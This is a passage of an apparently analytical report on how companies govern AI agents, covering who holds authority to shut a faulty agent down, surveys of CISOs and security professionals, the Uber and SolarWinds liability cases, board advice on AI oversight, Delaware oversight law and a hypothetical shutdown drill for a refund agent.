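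The records also need to include false stops and decisions not to stop. Otherwise, a team that halts every suspicious agent would look excellent, because its record would show only the faults it caught. For each alarm, the company should later note whether the fault was real, how long the agent was unavailable, what the interruption cost, and how much harm followed if nobody stopped the agent. With those figures, the company could replace the invented 47% with a threshold for its own agent.

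Comparing companies would be difficult because a company with clear authority may also have better monitoring and more careful staff. A large company could run a fairer test on its own agents. It might randomly split 40 similar low-risk agents into two groups of 20, letting the security team hold agents in one group without asking and requiring the business owner's approval in the other. If each agent had two alarms a year, the company would have 80 decisions to compare after one year. That should be enough to show a large difference in speed, such as two minutes against 20, but probably not a difference in rare, very costly failures.

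For those failures, companies would have to pool their records, perhaps through an insurer or an industry body that removed their names. Drills could provide some of the same information sooner. A company could stage the same fault on a weekday morning and on a Saturday night, and time how long staff took to notice it, find someone with the authority to stop the agent, and shut it down. Some drills should use an agent that looks faulty but is working properly, to show how often staff stop one without cause.

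## Whether CISOs have authority to match their responsibility

A drill can show whether a CISO is able to stop an agent, but not whether the company will blame the CISO if nobody stops it. Surveys suggest that nearly all CISOs now have some responsibility for AI, but the surveys contain much less about which decisions CISOs are allowed to make. Many CISOs also worry about what they could lose personally.

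### What companies ask of their CISOs

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) draws on a survey of 650 CISOs in nine countries, conducted by the research firm Oxford Economics in July and August 2025. Of these, 96% were responsible for AI governance and risk management. The share of CISOs concerned about personal liability for security incidents had risen from 56% to 78% in a year.

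The 96% figure covers very different amounts of responsibility. Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software, calls CISOs the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations, but also describes them vetting proposed uses of AI on committees with other departments. A CISO on such a committee can object to a refund agent before it goes live, but a committee seat does not give them the right to stop the agent once it is running.

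Other executives control much of what a CISO needs. Splunk notes that the chief financial officer often provides the money and that legal staff often direct the response to cyber incidents. When asked what made it hard to work with other executives, 85% of CISOs cited colleagues' weak understanding of cybersecurity and 71% cited disagreement over how much risk to accept. Separately, 73% said their leaders had unrealistic expectations of how fast they could fix vulnerabilities. These answers suggest that many CISOs feel under pressure, but Splunk gives no figure for how many have the authority to stop an AI system.

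Companies also argue over who owns AI security controls. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73% reported internal conflict over this. A year earlier, HiddenLayer found that 76% of organisations were debating which teams should control AI security, and with samples of this size the three-point difference could be chance. The number of respondents is also unclear, because HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) credits "500+ security professionals". Disputes over who pays for monitoring software would count as conflict here, as would disputes over who may halt an agent.

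In another vendor's survey, WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), responsibility for AI risk usually fell to the CIO or the IT department, though no single role had a majority. This finding and Splunk's 96% can both be true if most CISOs have some of the responsibility and few have all of it.

CIOs and CTOs, like CISOs, answer for agents that other people chose and set up. IBM's *2026 Tech Leader Study* (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds of the CIOs and CTOs said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track it (CIO Dive, 2026). Their organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents a year that people had to correct, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. About nine of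 these were severe and took more than four hours to contain.

### What professionals know about halting AI

More than 3,400 professionals worldwide answered the 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for people who audit, govern and secure computer systems. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed it would take no more than an hour, and 7% said it would take longer (ISACA, 2026).

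The poll also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. Among respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% named the CIO or CTO, and 13% named the CISO, while one in five did not know.

ISACA (2026) published the answers of its 681 European respondents separately, and some of them differ from the worldwide results:

| Answer | Worldwide (more than 3,400) | Europe (681) |
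|---|---|---|
| Do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system | 56% | 59% |
| Could halt it quickly | 32% within 60 minutes | 21% within 30 minutes |
| The board or an executive is ultimately responsible for harm | 28% | 38% |
| Do not know who is responsible for harm | 20% | 20% |
| People approve most AI actions beforehand | 36% | 40% |
| Confident that they could investigate and explain a serious incident | 43% | 42% |

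The time limits in the second row differ, so it does not show that Europeans are slower. The third row may reflect a real difference. The worldwide total includes the Europeans, so if ISACA counted every answer equally, only about a quarter of respondents elsewhere named the board or executives. Half did in Oceania, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026). Company law and custom vary between regions, and the mix of respondents' jobs might too.

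In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), only 12% of respondents worldwide said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had one, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). The other 49% presumably worked for organisations that had no documented process or did not test it regularly.

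A respondent who does not know the procedure may still work for a company that has one. The poll included auditors and privacy specialists, who would rarely shut down anything themselves. Suppose a company has 50 employees in these professions, and the four who take turns on call can halt any agent in ten minutes. If the other 46 have never seen the procedure, a poll of all 50 would find that 92% did not know how long a halt would take, even though the company was well prepared.

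In the survey behind ISACA's European announcement, 59% of respondents said they did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. The announcement suggests, based on the 21% figure, that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for longer than that. Because so many respondents did not know, the finding supports a more modest conclusion, that many people who check or secure AI do not know how long a shutdown takes.

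The confident answers should be read with the same caution. Although 32% of respondents believe they could halt AI within an hour, at most 12% have a regularly tested process, so at least 20% of all respondents are relying on a process their organisation does not regularly test. They may be right, but an untested shutdown can fail. The question also covered AI systems in general, and a chatbot that only answers questions is much easier to switch off than an agent with queued payments.

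Not knowing the procedure still causes trouble during an incident. An auditor who notices wrong refunds has to know whom to call. A CISO who does not know how long it takes to halt an agent cannot judge the risk they are responsible for. ISACA does not separate CISOs' answers from everyone else's, so it is unclear how many CISOs this describes.

### Joe Sullivan and the breach at Uber

Much of CISOs' fear of personal liability comes from two American cases. The first involved Joe Sullivan, who became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating Uber's data security after a 2014 breach. Sullivan gave a presentation to FTC staff and testified about Uber's practices, including encryption.

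In October 2016, hackers found access keys in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. According to Judge Margaret McKeown's appeal opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and got them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research. Uber paid them $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

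Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017, he falsely told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When the chief executive learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for prison, but in 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and again in an amended opinion that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

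In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026), Sullivan's lawyers present him as a man convicted for other people's decisions. They write that the previous chief executive approved the payment, 31 other employees knew of the incident, and the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose it. They add that the sentencing judge called the payment and the agreement "part of the ability to solve the problem". They also argue that prosecutors never showed that Sullivan lied to the FTC, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the statements on encryption that he approved.

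On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have considered whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court found that the omission did not affect the verdict, because the law also covers someone who causes a company to break its own duty to disclose. A security chief can therefore be guilty of obstruction without having the final say over disclosure.

### Tim Brown and the statements at SolarWinds

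The second case, a civil one, involved SolarWinds, a software company that disclosed in December 2020 that Russian state-sponsored hackers had breached its systems. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security and then played down the attack. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* describes this as the first time the SEC had sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity matter. The agency wanted financial penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of any other public company, according to CPO Magazine's *SEC Civil Actions Against SolarWinds and Its CISO Dismissed With Prejudice*.

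In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the claims, which he said "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation", as The Record reports. He also rejected the SEC's attempt to apply a law on accounting controls to cybersecurity. The remaining claims concerned a security statement on the company's website. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that SolarWinds had published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

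The case ended on 20 November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) records a dismissal "with prejudice", so the agency cannot bring the same claims again. Neither defendant admitted wrongdoing, and Brown kept his job throughout. The SEC said the decision was at its own discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

Both cases were about disclosure or concealment. Neither Sullivan nor Brown was accused of failing to stop a system in time, and neither case involved an AI agent. The cases offer little reason to think that a CISO who makes an honest mistake about a shutdown, and reports it accurately, would face similar charges.

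A CISO could still get into similar trouble over an agent. Suppose the imaginary shop were a public company, and its CISO told customers that staff could stop any agent within five minutes, knowing that the payment system accepted old tokens for an hour. After a large loss, shareholders might claim that the statement had misled them. Reynolds, Ravi and Ringrose (2025), in *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*, warn that any public statement by a CISO, even outside a formal filing, can lead to such claims from private shareholders as well as the SEC. They advise CISOs to have public statements checked for accuracy, keep security policies up to date, follow them and document that they did.

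Reynolds and colleagues, who are lawyers in private practice, also note that the current SEC still intends to pursue individuals when it sees a viable fraud case. Its disclosure rules also remain in force, and they require a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A CISO who stops an agent may therefore have to help work out quickly what the agent did and how much it matters to investors.

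Splunk's survey took place after SolarWinds and the SEC had reached a provisional settlement but before the case was dismissed, so fewer CISOs might express concern now. On the other hand, Sullivan has since lost his last appeal. CISOs may also fear being fired or having their reputation damaged more than being sued, and both can happen without a court finding that they did anything wrong.

### Two ways to close the gap

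One response is to give CISOs more authority. If a company expects its CISO to keep agents from causing harm, the CISO needs to be able to stop one, even when the manager who uses it objects. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* says that one person should coordinate AI risk management and make key decisions, though it does not name the CISO. A CISO who already leads on AI policy is an obvious candidate.

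More power could also make a CISO less cautious about approving agents. If a CISO cannot stop a live agent, their only good chance to prevent harm is to refuse it or insist on very tight limits before launch. If the same CISO had a reliable right to stop the refund agent later, they might accept a daily cap of $50,000 instead of $10,000.

But the authority to shut agents down would cover only part of a CISO's responsibility for AI, which also includes privacy, suppliers and the quality of agents' decisions. A CISO who can shut down an agent that screens job applicants may still have no way of noticing that it rejects qualified people. CIOs and CTOs could demand the same authority, since most of those in IBM's study also answered for AI they did not fully control. Giving all three the final say over the same agent would create a new dispute over who decides.

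The other response is to take some responsibility away from CISOs, on the grounds that it always belonged to the business. Deloitte's model makes a business owner accountable for each agent. Deloitte also expects business leaders to set the company's risk thresholds and the CISO to connect their decisions with security. Similarly, about twice as many of ISACA's respondents held the board or executives ultimately responsible for harm as held the CISO responsible. However, many of them work in security or related fields and may prefer the blame to fall elsewhere.

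Formally reassigning responsibility may not change much in practice. A head of customer service who knows little about access tokens will ask the CISO whether the refund agent is safe and will probably follow the advice. If the agent then loses $50,000, both of them will have to explain it. Splunk recommends that CISOs and other executives share accountability for important security work. This reflects how companies operate, but a company would still need to say who decides when the executives disagree.

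A company could combine the two responses by letting its CISO pause an agent while making the business owner answer for the agent's ordinary mistakes. The remaining disagreement is over who should prevail when the CISO wants an agent off and the business owner, having heard the reasons, wants it on. Those who want stronger CISOs think the business owner will usually underestimate the danger, while those who would return responsibility to the business think the CISO will usually overlook how much the company would lose by stopping the agent.

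### Evidence that would decide between them

None of these surveys asked respondents both who would answer for a loss caused by a particular agent and who could have prevented it. Splunk's respondents were all CISOs, who may notice the limits of their own power more readily than others. A better survey would choose one agent in each company and ask the CISO, the business owner and the chief executive both questions separately. If all three said that the CISO would take the blame but only the business owner could stop the agent, the CISO's authority would fall short of their responsibility. If each named someone different, the company would first have to agree on its rules.

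Records of past incidents would be stronger evidence than opinions, provided they included what the CISO had asked for beforehand and whom the company blamed afterwards:

| What the records show | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The CISO asked to restrict an agent, an executive refused, and the company blamed the CISO for the loss | More power for the CISO |
| The company blamed the CISO for a commercial misjudgement, such as refund rules that were too generous | Returning responsibility to the business |
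| The CISO had the right to stop the agent, knew of the fault and did not act | Better training or clearer triggers, since the authority already existed |
| The executive who kept the agent running took the blame | Leaving the arrangement alone |

The first pattern would need careful interpretation, because a CISO who objects to every agent will sometimes be right. If a CISO asked to stop 20 agents and two later caused serious losses, the executives who refused may have made reasonable decisions in the other 18 cases. Whether they were right overall would depend on whether the two losses cost more than the 20 shutdowns would have.

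Companies are unlikely to publish such records, especially when someone has lost a job. A survey could provide part of the answer by asking CISOs how often in the past year they wanted to stop or restrict an agent, how often someone overruled them, and what the agent did next. If few had been overruled, a lack of formal power would probably not be their main problem.

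## What boards and executives are advised to oversee

When a CISO wants to shut down an agent that the business owner wants to keep running, the dispute goes to the chief executive, and the board may later have to explain the result. Consultants, law firms and directors' associations gave boards a lot of advice on AI in 2026, but only some of it covers shutting an agent down.

### Which advice covers shutdown

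The most direct advice comes from the Australian law firm MinterEllison. In *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) say directors should ask whether the company can shut an agent down immediately. They say staff should be able to do this without specialist knowledge, and the company should test it like any other business-continuity measure. This would help a supervisor who spots a wrong refund on a Saturday, although a simple shutdown button can leave the agent's access tokens working. The firm also suggests "bright lines", actions no agent may take alone, such as making an irreversible payment above a set amount.

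In *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm EY advises boards to ask management to show five controls within 90 days, under a named executive. Four limit what agents may do, how fast they may do it and what outside content they may trust. The fifth combines a kill switch, ways to undo changes and a rehearsed incident plan.

*Stop Hallucinating* (2026), by Solway and Flynn of the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, comes closest to addressing who has the authority to shut an agent down. It describes an imaginary company where several executives have each introduced their own AI tools. After a customer complains, nobody can say who is able to shut the systems down. The board then demands a single accountable executive, a central inventory and a standard report. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) advises directors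 to ask whether management has identified and tested its shutdown mechanisms, and to expect proof that they work in practice.

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) mostly treats risk from AI agents as part of cybersecurity. Its *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), written with the Internet Security Alliance, advises boards to review incident plans every year and make sure staff rehearse them. The handbook's *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026) adds questions about agents' access and a tested "plan B" if an AI system fails, but none about who may stop an agent. In a separate NACD article, *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, Brown (2026) recommends written thresholds for telling the board about an AI failure, and exercises that clarify who decides.

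McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, an edited panel discussion held with NACD, offers only general advice. The speakers want clear accountability, a defined risk appetite, and good reporting. They do not mention shutdown.

| Adviser | Who holds authority | Risk limits | Tests | Reports to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues (MinterEllison) | No role named; staff should need no specialist knowledge | Bright lines | Test shutdown like business continuity | AI reporting that supports oversight |
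| EY | A named executive shows the controls | Limits on access, speed and number of changes | Simulate an incident | Five controls within 90 days |
| Solway and Flynn (Bennett Jones) | One accountable executive with clear decision rights | Risk tiers for each use of AI | Testing and rollback plans | A dashboard at every meeting |
| KPMG | Someone accountable for supervising each system | Limits on each agent's authority | Test override and shutdown | Proof that controls work in practice |
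| NACD | An owner for incident response | Appetite for cyber risk, in money | Incident exercises; a tested plan B | A cyber-risk brief at every meeting |
| McKinsey | Clear accountability in general | A defined risk appetite | No shutdown test | Transparent reporting and escalation |

None of these advisers tells the board whether to give shutdown authority to the security team, the business owner or someone else. A board could follow the advice of all six and still have a CISO and a head of customer service who each believe they have the final say.

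Most of the six organizations giving this advice gain if boards worry about agents. MinterEllison's guide ends with an invitation to contact its AI advisory team, KPMG sells AI assurance, EY and McKinsey sell consulting, Bennett Jones advises and defends directors, and NACD sells memberships and training. The six are also not fully independent of one another, since EY staff helped write NACD's handbook and NACD helped convene McKinsey's panel.

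### What Delaware law requires of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts help define their directors' duties. Under a line of cases named after the healthcare company Caremark, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and must not consciously ignore the system's warnings. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, note that a Delaware court extended this reasoning to cybersecurity in 2021, and they think courts may also extend it to AI where AI is critical to the business.

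Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show what the duty involves. Shareholders sued on the company's behalf after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The court let the claims proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. Boeing settled, created a safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

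In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off another 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again. They listed 95 pages of warnings that they said the directors had ignored, many from the board's own safety reports. The court dismissed the case in August 2026. To count as a "red flag", a warning must reach the directors, point clearly to illegality or serious harm to the company, and be closely connected to what then goes wrong. Directors are liable only if they consciously ignore such a warning.

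A board therefore has little reason to fear a report that some agents are hard to stop. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, 2026) explains that courts generally defer to a board's choice of how to respond to a risk, even if the choice turns out badly. Directors who heard that the refund agent could lose $50,000 a day and accepted that risk would almost certainly not be liable.

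The position changes if directors knowingly let the company break the law. Yim and colleagues contrast Boeing with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which the court allowed claims to proceed. The bank's directors had allegedly taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue. A board would be in a similar position if it learned that an agent was unlawfully rejecting job applicants and kept the agent running until a cheaper replacement was ready.

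### The duty of officers, and how rarely anyone is liable

In January 2023, a judge extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders had accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. According to the summary of the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), officers must deal with red flags in their own area or report them upward. They also cannot dismiss credible evidence of lawbreaking because another department is responsible for it.

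A CISO who counts as an officer would owe this duty for security. If she discovers that the payment system accepts tokens for an hour after they are cancelled, she has to fix the problem or tell her superiors. She can report that nobody is able to shut down agents even if she lacks the authority to do it herself. Once she reports a problem, the executives above her have to respond. The board can generally rely on what officers tell it unless it has reason to doubt them.

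Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they act in bad faith, so an honest mistake or even gross negligence is not enough. The court dismissed the McDonald's suit a few weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit* (2023). *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge who decided the original Caremark case as calling an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The first completed trial of such a claim, involving the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, ended only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win.

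*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk. Shareholders have begun to sue boards over how companies train their AI models. The D&O Diary (2026) describes a suit against Adobe's directors over copyrighted training material, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a similar one filed in California. Neither suit concerns a failure to stop an AI agent. Directors have better reasons than the fear of being sued to ask about shutting agents down, because a company can lose a great deal of money without anyone acting in bad faith.

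### A board report on agents

Deloitte suggests six measures of how well a company governs its AI. Suppose the imaginary shop now has 50 known agents and reports on all six measures. It also reports the result of its last shutdown drill and the number of processes that staff could not run by hand. That last number matters if a provider withdraws its model.

| Measure | Invented result | How it can mislead |
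|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 46 of 50 | It leaves out agents that nobody has found |
| Agents with only the access they need | 40 of 50 | The other ten may be the most dangerous |
| Time to revoke an agent's access | 10 minutes on average | A few slow cases can disappear in the average |
| High-impact decisions with an audit trail | 9,800 of 10,000 | The missing 200 may all come from one agent, and a recorded decision can still be wrong |
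| Unresolved exceptions to policy | 6, down from 15 | Managers may have closed the other nine by relaxing the policy |
| Time to detect and contain an incident | 45 minutes on average | It leaves out incidents that nobody noticed |
| Last shutdown drill | Refunds stopped after 14 minutes; target 10 | Staff may have known that the drill was coming |
| Processes with no manual fallback | 3 of 18 | Staff may have forgotten how to do the work in the other 15 |

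Some of these figures can get worse when the company gets better at finding problems. If the security team finds 20 unknown agents, the share with an owner falls from 92% to 66%. If it discovers an agent that has been corrupting records for a month, the average time to detect and contain an incident rises. A CISO whose bonus depended on either figure would have a reason not to look for such agents. The report should therefore list newly found agents and long-hidden faults separately, and directors should not treat finding them as a failure.

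An average can also obscure slow revocations. If revocation took four minutes for each of 45 agents and 64 minutes for each of the other five, the shop would report an average of ten minutes. If the payroll agent is one of the five, the board should hear about the 64 minutes. Because a token can still work after an agent's identity is disabled, the shop should stop timing only when the payment system refuses the agent's requests.

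A board can learn little about financial losses from counts of agents and exceptions. Rich Isenberg, the partner who moderated McKinsey's panel, said that fewer than a quarter of boards look at cybersecurity measures related to business impact. The shop could add a short list of the agents that could do the most harm, with the largest loss each could cause before someone stopped it. For the refund agent, the shop would list $50,000 a day and would have to describe the exposure of customer records in words.

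All this would fit in NACD's sample format for cyber risk, a two-page memo with a dashboard. For each bad result, the memo should list who will fix it and by when. Debevoise points out that the company's records of the diagnosis, owner and response for each reported risk helped the directors in the Boeing case.

### A shutdown drill from alert to restart

A drill tests the report's claims. The shop could run one on a Saturday with a copy of the refund agent and imaginary customers, so that no real money is paid out. At 2 p.m. the organisers introduce a fault that makes the agent pay every claim at full speed. They have told the executives that a drill will happen this quarter, but not when.

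| Time | What happens | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:06 p.m. | An alert reports more than 150 refunds in an hour | Security analyst on duty | Revoke the agent's payment token, which she does at 2:08 |
| 2:35 p.m. | The head of customer service has not answered, but her deputy does | Deputy head of customer service | Which urgent claims staff will handle by hand |
| 3:00 p.m. | The organisers announce that the agent has also emailed customer records to a stranger | CISO | Treat the event as an attack and cut off all the agent's access |
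| 3:20 p.m. | The CISO describes the exposed records | General counsel, the company's chief lawyer | Whether to notify customers or regulators, and whether investors need to know |
| 3:30 p.m. | The general counsel briefs the chief executive | Chief executive | Call the chair of the board |
| 6:08 p.m. | The analyst's four-hour authority expires | Chief operating officer | Keep the agent off until Monday |
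| Monday, 10 a.m. | A corrected copy passes its tests | Head of customer service, with the CISO's agreement | Restart with a daily cap of $10,000 |

In this drill, the analyst acted quickly, but the payment system kept accepting the old token until 2:14. The agent therefore paid out a simulated $42,000, including $18,000 after the order to stop it. The head of customer service could not be reached, and her deputy took almost half an hour to respond.

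The shop could follow Brown's advice by writing down a few thresholds for calling the chair, such as any suspected disclosure of customer records, a loss above $1 million, or a critical process that stays off for more than a day. The emailed records would meet the first threshold, but the refunds alone would not require a call. NACD's handbook sets a 24-hour limit for updating the board, counted from when the company determines that an incident is material. That determination can take days, and a chair would probably want to know sooner.

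At its next meeting, the board should see one page on the drill. The page should give the 14 minutes and the $18,000, explain that the payment system was slow to reject the token, name the engineer who will fix this, and set a date for repeating the drill. The directors do not need the logs. They should ask whether the shop's other agents use the same payment system, since the same delay would affect those agents.

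In NACD's handbook, EY reports that 58% of the 80 large companies it studied disclosed rehearsing cyber incidents in 2025, up from 3% in 2019. Part of the rise may reflect greater willingness to disclose these exercises. A standard cyber exercise may also fail to prepare a company for an agent failure, because it usually begins with an intruder, and the refund agent can use up its daily budget without one.

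### How closely boards should be involved

Advisers disagree about how much of this work directors should do. Evans and colleagues think boards probably need to give more input in the short term, while companies are still learning to govern agents. Solway and Flynn want AI on the agenda of every meeting and list 30 issues for directors to consider. By contrast, Guy Gecht, who chairs Logitech's board, said on McKinsey's panel that "the board’s role is not to manage AI". He wants boards to make sure the company moves fast enough, with clear limits where failure is unacceptable. Bafus and colleagues add that directors who use AI tools to analyse company data themselves may start to second-guess management's operational decisions.

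Closer involvement has practical limits. A board that spent ten minutes on each of Solway and Flynn's 30 issues would need five hours. Directors who approved every agent's limits would slow the company down and mostly repeat what executives had told them. They would also find it harder to criticise arrangements they had designed themselves.

A board that only receives reports may never learn that its executives disagree about who has authority over an agent. The CISO and the business owner each have a reason to describe the rules in their own favour, and the chief executive may prefer not to choose between them. Directors can reasonably insist on a written rule for whose decision prevails when executives disagree, and approve it for the few agents that could seriously harm the company. They can leave the rest to a decision-rights table that management maintains. This takes one discussion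 a year, plus another whenever a drill shows that the rule does not work.

How involved a board should be also depends on the business. A bank whose agents approve loans has more reason to form a board committee on the subject than a shop whose agents answer questions about deliveries. Bernhardt (2026), in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents*, recommends that boards look at what agents change in the organisation instead of how many tasks they complete, which is a sensible way to distinguish the bank from the shop.

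### Whether the advice reduces losses

None of these advisers offers evidence that companies following their advice on agents lose less money. NACD says the six principles in its handbook are "independently validated" and have improved security budgeting and outcomes. But they concern cybersecurity in general, and a company could apply all six and still be unable to stop an agent.

Sneider (2026), in *The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set*, cites a survey of 772 directors and executives by the consultancy Protiviti and the recruitment platform BoardProspects. Among organisations reporting high returns on AI, 63% discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. Sneider concludes that boards that always discuss AI are 4.8 times more likely to achieve high returns. That number is 63 divided by 13, so it compares how common these discussions are in the two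 groups, not how likely boards that hold them are to achieve high returns. Companies with high returns may also discuss AI more because it matters more to them.

Boeing shows that board oversight can satisfy a court without preventing an accident. By 2024 its board had a safety committee with expert members, received regular reports and discussed safety at every meeting. A door plug still came off one of its planes because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back, and regulators then identified 97 alleged breaches of the rules. Legal advice to boards aims largely to help directors show that they made an honest effort, which is useful to them but is a lower standard than stopping an agent in time.

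Drills are more likely to reduce losses, because they can uncover faults that a company can then fix and measure. If the shop makes its payment system reject cancelled tokens immediately and repeats the drill, the refunds should stop after eight minutes instead of 14. That would save $18,000 each time the agent failed this way at full speed.
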